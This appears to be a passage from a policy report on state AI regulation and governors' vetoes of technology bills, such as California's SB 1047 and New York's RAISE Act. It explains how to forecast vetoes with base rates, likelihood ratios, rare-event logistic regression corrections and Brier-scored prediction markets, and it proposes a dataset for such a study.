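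The order targeted rules like Colorado's, and the White House had promised to spare child protection laws. Rules on chatbots and children spread quickly after a veto, but Colorado's approach collapsed after the governor signed it into law. Federal policy and the ordinary politics of each subject both predict these outcomes, so this comparison can't show which mattered.

The executive order can't explain the early failures, because they came before it. Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 about two months before House Republicans had even proposed the ten-year moratorium. Colorado first delayed its law before the order, and no other state had followed Colorado by October 2025, when the order had not yet been issued. The order and the lawsuits may have hastened the 2026 rewrite, though.

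Federal pressure can also push states to act. Lamont defended state AI rules in 2026 by pointing to the federal government's failure to pass any. The Future of Privacy Forum's Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors. A researcher could look for a deterrent effect by comparing states that stood to lose a lot of broadband money with states that stood to lose little. Counting bills before and after the order would not separate any deterrent effect from an increase in bills by states defying the order.

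The wording Congress chooses could change how a veto affects a state. If Congress banned "new" obligations but spared existing laws, California, New York and Illinois could keep theirs, while a state whose governor had vetoed a frontier AI bill might lose the chance to pass another. Under floor preemption, the federal minimum would apply in that state despite the veto, and its legislature could still try to pass a stricter law.

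## How would one forecast a veto, and how far can the forecast be trusted?

The simplest forecast is the rate at which governors veto bills in general. MultiState put the national rate at 4.4 percent of the bills sent to governors in the 2025–2026 sessions, a figure it calculated while some sessions were still under way. A better forecast adjusts this base rate for what the forecaster knows about the bill, the governor and the state.

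### From a base rate to a probability

The adjustment is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 4.4 percent chance equals odds of 0.044/0.956, or 0.046. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, the share of vetoed bills with a given feature divided by the share of signed bills with it. If half of vetoed bills and a tenth of signed bills regulated the whole economy, the ratio would be 5 and the odds of a veto for such a bill would be 0.23. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, 0.23/1.23, or about 19 percent.

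The ratio of 5 is only an illustration. With these numbers, the governor still signs four out of five such bills, because governors veto so few bills overall.

The state's own veto rate changes the forecast much more. The table applies the same invented ratio to five states, using counts from the Washington State Legislature's *Statistical Summary 2025* (2025), Kiowa County Press' *Colorado governor discusses vetoing 12 of his party's bills* (2026), Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025), New York Focus and the Arizona Capitol Times (2025).

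| State and year | Vetoes | Bills | Veto rate | Forecast with a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2025 | 1 | 423 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Colorado, 2026 | 12 | 449 | 2.7% | 12% |
| All states, 2025–2026 | about 820 | under 19,000 | 4.4% | 19% |
| California, 2025 | 123 | 917 | 13.4% | 44% |
| New York, 2025 | 140 | 854 | 16.4% | 50% |
| Arizona, 2025 | 174 | 439 | 39.6% | 77% |

These rates depend on which vetoes are counted. Washington's governor also struck parts of nine other bills, and counting those would raise the state's rate to 2.4 percent. In Arizona, where a Democratic governor faces a Republican legislature, 28 of the 174 vetoed bills made up two House budgets. Leaving them out lowers the rate to about 36 percent.

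The veto rate also depends partly on the governor. California governors' rates have ranged from 1 to 35 percent, which would put the forecast anywhere from 5 to 73 percent. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has no veto record yet. The state's average over the past decade, 15 percent, is a reasonable starting point because both governors in those years were Democrats with a Democratic legislature, as Becerra will be. That rate gives a forecast of 47 percent.

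### Counting a ratio instead of inventing one

One can estimate a few likelihood ratios from actual lists of bills. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed six of the 25 major California technology bills on EPIC's list. Those six are 4.9 percent of his 123 vetoes, while the 19 he signed are 2.4 percent of his 794 signatures. The likelihood ratio for being a major technology bill is therefore about 2. With only six vetoes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5, so the data are compatible with no effect.

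A ratio for a particular design feature is even less reliable. Two of the eight vetoed AI bills compared earlier would have kept a product off the market because of what it might do, but none of the six signed bills would have. The ratio is infinite because its denominator is zero. Statisticians call this problem separation. Ordinary logistic regression fails when it occurs because no finite estimate fits best.

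A standard remedy is penalized likelihood, which pulls extreme estimates toward the middle. Statistical Horizons' *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* suggests that a case could be made for always using it. For a simple comparison like this one, it amounts to adding half a bill to each of the four groups (vetoed or signed, with the feature or without). The ratio becomes (2.5/9)/(0.5/7), or about 4, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 70. That gives a bill of this kind on Becerra's desk a 41 percent chance of a veto, with a range from 4 to 92 percent.

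Multiplying several ratios together is valid only if the features are independent among vetoed bills and among signed ones, but broad bills tend to attract more organized opponents. If every broad bill had strong opposition and no other bill did, knowing about the opposition would add nothing. A forecaster who started from the national figure and multiplied the odds by 5 for each feature would still raise the forecast from 19 to 54 percent at the second step.

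Many of the suspected causes of vetoes overlap. Newsom was in his last term, was likely to run for president and governed a state with a large AI industry, so we can't separate the effects of these factors by looking only at his decisions.

### Why vetoes need special statistics

Logistic regression, which the death penalty study used, accounts for overlap between features. It adds an amount for each feature to a starting value, the intercept, to get the logarithm of the odds. King and Zeng (2001) showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that the method tends to underestimate the chance of rare events, such as presidential vetoes. By rare, they meant dozens to thousands of times less common than the alternative. Governors' vetoes are only mildly rare by that standard, since governors across the country let about 22 bills become law for each one they veto, and Newsom signed between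 six and seven for each veto.

The underestimate arises because a few vetoes give a poor picture of the range of bills that can be vetoed. King and Zeng give a rough formula for the error in a simple model's intercept, (*p* − 0.5)/(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of bills and *p* the veto rate. With 500 bills and 30 vetoes, the error is −0.016, which makes the estimated odds of a veto less than 2 percent too low. With 50 bills and two vetoes, it is −0.24, which makes them about a fifth too low. The correction subtracts an estimate of this error and matters most in studies of a single state.

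Their second correction accounts for uncertainty in the estimates. Using only the best estimates ignores the chance that they are wrong, which pushes a forecast too far from 50 percent. The correction adds approximately (0.5 − *p*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × *v* to the forecast, where *p* is now the forecast for one bill and *v* is the variance of its estimated log-odds. For a forecast of 10 percent with a standard error of 0.8, *v* is 0.64 and the corrected forecast is 12.3 percent.

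King and Zeng's advice on collecting data is probably more useful here than either correction. Vetoes carry more information than signatures, so a researcher can code every veto and only a random sample of signed bills. Coding more than about two to five signed bills per veto is rarely worth the effort. The smaller sample would leave time to read each bill closely and look up who lobbied on it.

Such a sample has a higher share of vetoes than the true rate, so the researcher has to correct the model's intercept. Suppose the sample has 30 vetoes and 120 signed bills, a veto rate of 20 percent, and the true rate is 4.4 percent. The uncorrected odds are too high by a factor of (0.956/0.044) × (0.2/0.8), or 5.4. A bill that the uncorrected model gives a 50 percent chance of a veto has about a 16 percent chance after the correction.

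Neither correction increases the number of vetoes, which limits how many predictors a model can use. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten events per predictor in a regression, and only vetoes count as events here, however many signed bills the data include. The earlier tables list nineteen vetoed technology safety bills, and a thorough search might find thirty, enough for about three predictors. A model that used party control, breadth and the state's usual veto rate would have to leave out industry concentration and national ambition. A model with ten predictors might fit every past decision and still forecast the next one badly.

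### Which cases the data leave out

The data contain only bills that reached a governor, so they would omit Connecticut's SB 2, which died twice under a veto threat. Governors also bargain in ways that produce milder bills. Axios' *How Colorado Gov. Jared Polis shaped his final legislative session* (2026) reports that Polis used his 2026 State of the State speech to warn legislators to focus on areas of agreement or face vetoes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that Hochul's proposed rewrite of the RAISE Act weakened its rules on disclosing catastrophic risks.

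Polis could easily have signed HB 1286, the 2026 bill on driverless commercial vehicles, instead of vetoing it. The Miami Herald reported that his office had suggested limiting the human-driver rule to oversized vehicles, school buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials, and that the changes were rejected. If legislators had accepted them, a researcher would find a signed bill with a narrow driver requirement and might conclude that Polis had no objection to such rules.

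Veto records can hide a strong effect when legislators remove provisions the governor opposes before passing a bill. Suppose that 20 bills include a right to sue, the governor objects to 15 of them, and legislators remove the provision from 14. Six bills reach the governor with the right to sue, and the governor vetoes one. The veto rate for bills with the provision is then 17 percent, even though the governor opposed it three times out of four.

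A second problem is that a few governors supply most of the cases. Newsom issued twelve of the nineteen vetoes, Polis three, Hochul two, and Youngkin and Scott one each. A model fitted to these vetoes would mostly describe Newsom, who will consider no more bills. Some vetoes also repeat earlier ones. The Arizona Capitol Times found that at least 18 of the bills Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed in 2025 were ones she had already vetoed in 2023 or 2024. Counting such repeats as separate cases would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

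Well-known vetoes are also easier to find than obscure ones. King and Zeng warn against selecting events and non-events in different ways, such as by comparing cancer patients at one hospital with a random sample of the population. A researcher who took vetoed technology bills from the news and signed ones from the statute book would make the same mistake. Controversy, lobbying and strictness would all appear to cause vetoes, partly because they cause news coverage. The sample of fourteen AI bills compared earlier has this flaw too, since it was not random.

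### How have published forecasts done?

Nobody appears to publish regular veto forecasts for technology bills. But traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, have given probabilities for a few famous bills. These forecasts can be scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

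| Question | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Newsom veto SB 1047? | 77% | Yes | 0.05 |
| Will the RAISE Act become law? (Manifold, first market) | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Will the RAISE Act become law? (Good Judgment Open) | 58.8% | Yes | 0.17 |
| Will the RAISE Act become law? (Manifold, second market) | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
| Will California enact an AI safety bill in 2025? | 52% | Yes | 0.23 |

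The SB 1047 figure comes from Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, which also gave a 6 percent chance that the bill would become law unsigned. The post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* recorded the 80 percent figure on December 8, 2025, less than two weeks before Hochul agreed to sign. The other figures come from Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* and Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*. The California forecast reflects the chance that the legislature would pass a bill as well as the chance of a veto.

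Traders did much better than the base rate on SB 1047, where relying on California's usual 15 percent veto rate would have scored 0.72. The base rate did better on the RAISE Act, because New York's 2025 veto rate implies an 84 percent chance of a signature, which scores 0.03. That comparison is slightly unfair to the traders, who could not have known the full year's rate. Scores also depend on when the forecast is read. The Good Judgment Open forecast had risen by almost 28 points in a day, so a reading one day earlier would have scored 0.47 instead of 0.17.

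In *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion from before Newsom's SB 1047 decision, the opening post took a base rate of about 15 percent and asked why the prediction market was so much higher. One reply put the chance of a veto at 80 percent and another at about 60. Starting from 15 percent, these imply likelihood ratios of about 23 and 8.5, well above the estimate of 4 for bills that would keep a product off the market.

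The person who said 80 percent argued that the base rate was a poor guide because Representative Nancy Pelosi's opposition to a state bill was so unusual. Another commenter guessed that few bills reaching Newsom had drawn as many Democratic no votes as SB 1047, which had seven, but had not checked. This could be tested, and the number of no votes from the governor's own party would be easy to add to any model as a predictor.

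The event being forecast can also be hard to define, as it was for the RAISE Act. In Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, the market's creator ruled that signing a weakened version would count as the bill becoming law, but signing a near-copy of California's SB 53 would not. The signed version fell in between. The creator sold their own position, asked two AI models whether it was still the same bill, and settled the market as "Has become law" after both agreed that it was. Traders were therefore forecasting that judgment as well as Hochul's decision.

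### A better study

Nobody appears to have published a dataset of both vetoed and signed technology bills. The death penalty study has the right structure but covers a different subject. Ballotpedia's *Administrative state 2025 legislation* (2025) tracks bills on the powers of government agencies and counted 24 vetoes by eleven governors that year, seven of which legislators overrode. Arizona Capitol Times' *All the bills Gov. Katie Hobbs vetoed since taking office in 2023* (2026) has a searchable database of 390 vetoes sorted by category, sponsor and session, but it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio because it has no signed bills.

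A researcher could start with every bill sent to a governor in the fifty states since 2018, when California passed its privacy law. LegiScan offers downloadable datasets by state and session. Keyword searches would miss some bills. For example, LegiScan's *Colorado Legislature* (2026) summarizes HB 1210, the vetoed bill on AI-set prices and wages, as a limit on using "intimate personal data" to make inferences about a person's finances, and doesn't mention AI. Two people who don't know which bills were vetoed would need to classify the borderline ones.

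They would then code every veto and a random sample of about five times as many signed bills.

| Variable | What to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Signed as passed, signed after an agreed rewrite, unsigned, vetoed, vetoed with an agreed replacement | New York's negotiated bills fit neither "signed" nor "vetoed" |
| Design | Number of industries covered, bans, penalties, who can sue | Coders must use the bill's text and not the veto message |
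| Lobbying | Groups on each side, and their size | Most states don't require groups to disclose their side |
| Party | Party control, override threshold, no votes from the governor's party | Hardly any divided-government cases so far |
| Term | Years in office, and whether the governor can run again | Virginia's governors are always in a last term |
| Frame | Reasons given in the veto message | Signed bills have no veto message |

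The veto message in the last row doesn't exist until the governor has vetoed the bill, so it can only help forecast what happens to a successor bill, not the veto itself.

The outcome needs several categories because the official record can be misleading. It counts some rewritten bills, like the RAISE Act, as signed, and some bills that the governor has agreed to as vetoed. In December 2025, City & State described a New York bill that would "technically receive a veto" even though Hochul had agreed to sign a new version of it.

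To catch bills that died under a veto threat, the researcher should also follow every technology bill that passed at least one chamber and record the date of any public objection by the governor. Comparing the text at that stage with the final text would show what legislators removed. This second dataset would be larger and messier, but it is the only way to count cases like Connecticut's.

The usual test is to fit the model on early years and check its forecasts for later ones. Of the nineteen vetoes, only one came before 2024 and five came in 2024. Fitting on the years through 2024 would leave thirteen vetoes to forecast but only six to learn from, too few for even one predictor under the rule of thumb.

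One solution is to estimate the effects of party, term and override rules from the hundreds of vetoes issued each year on all subjects, and use the technology bills only to estimate the effects of design features. Another is to refit the model every January and publish forecasts for the coming session before any governor acts. The researcher should also leave out one governor at a time and forecast that governor's decisions from everyone else's. If the model works only when Newsom is in the data, it reflects his decisions rather than a pattern shared by governors.

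A forecasting model should be compared with the state's own veto rate in earlier years, since a model that can't beat that rate adds nothing. Fifty vetoes would be enough for a model with about five predictors. Known vetoes of technology bills have come at about six a year since 2024, so there wouldn't be fifty until the early 2030s unless a full search finds many that weren't reported in the news.
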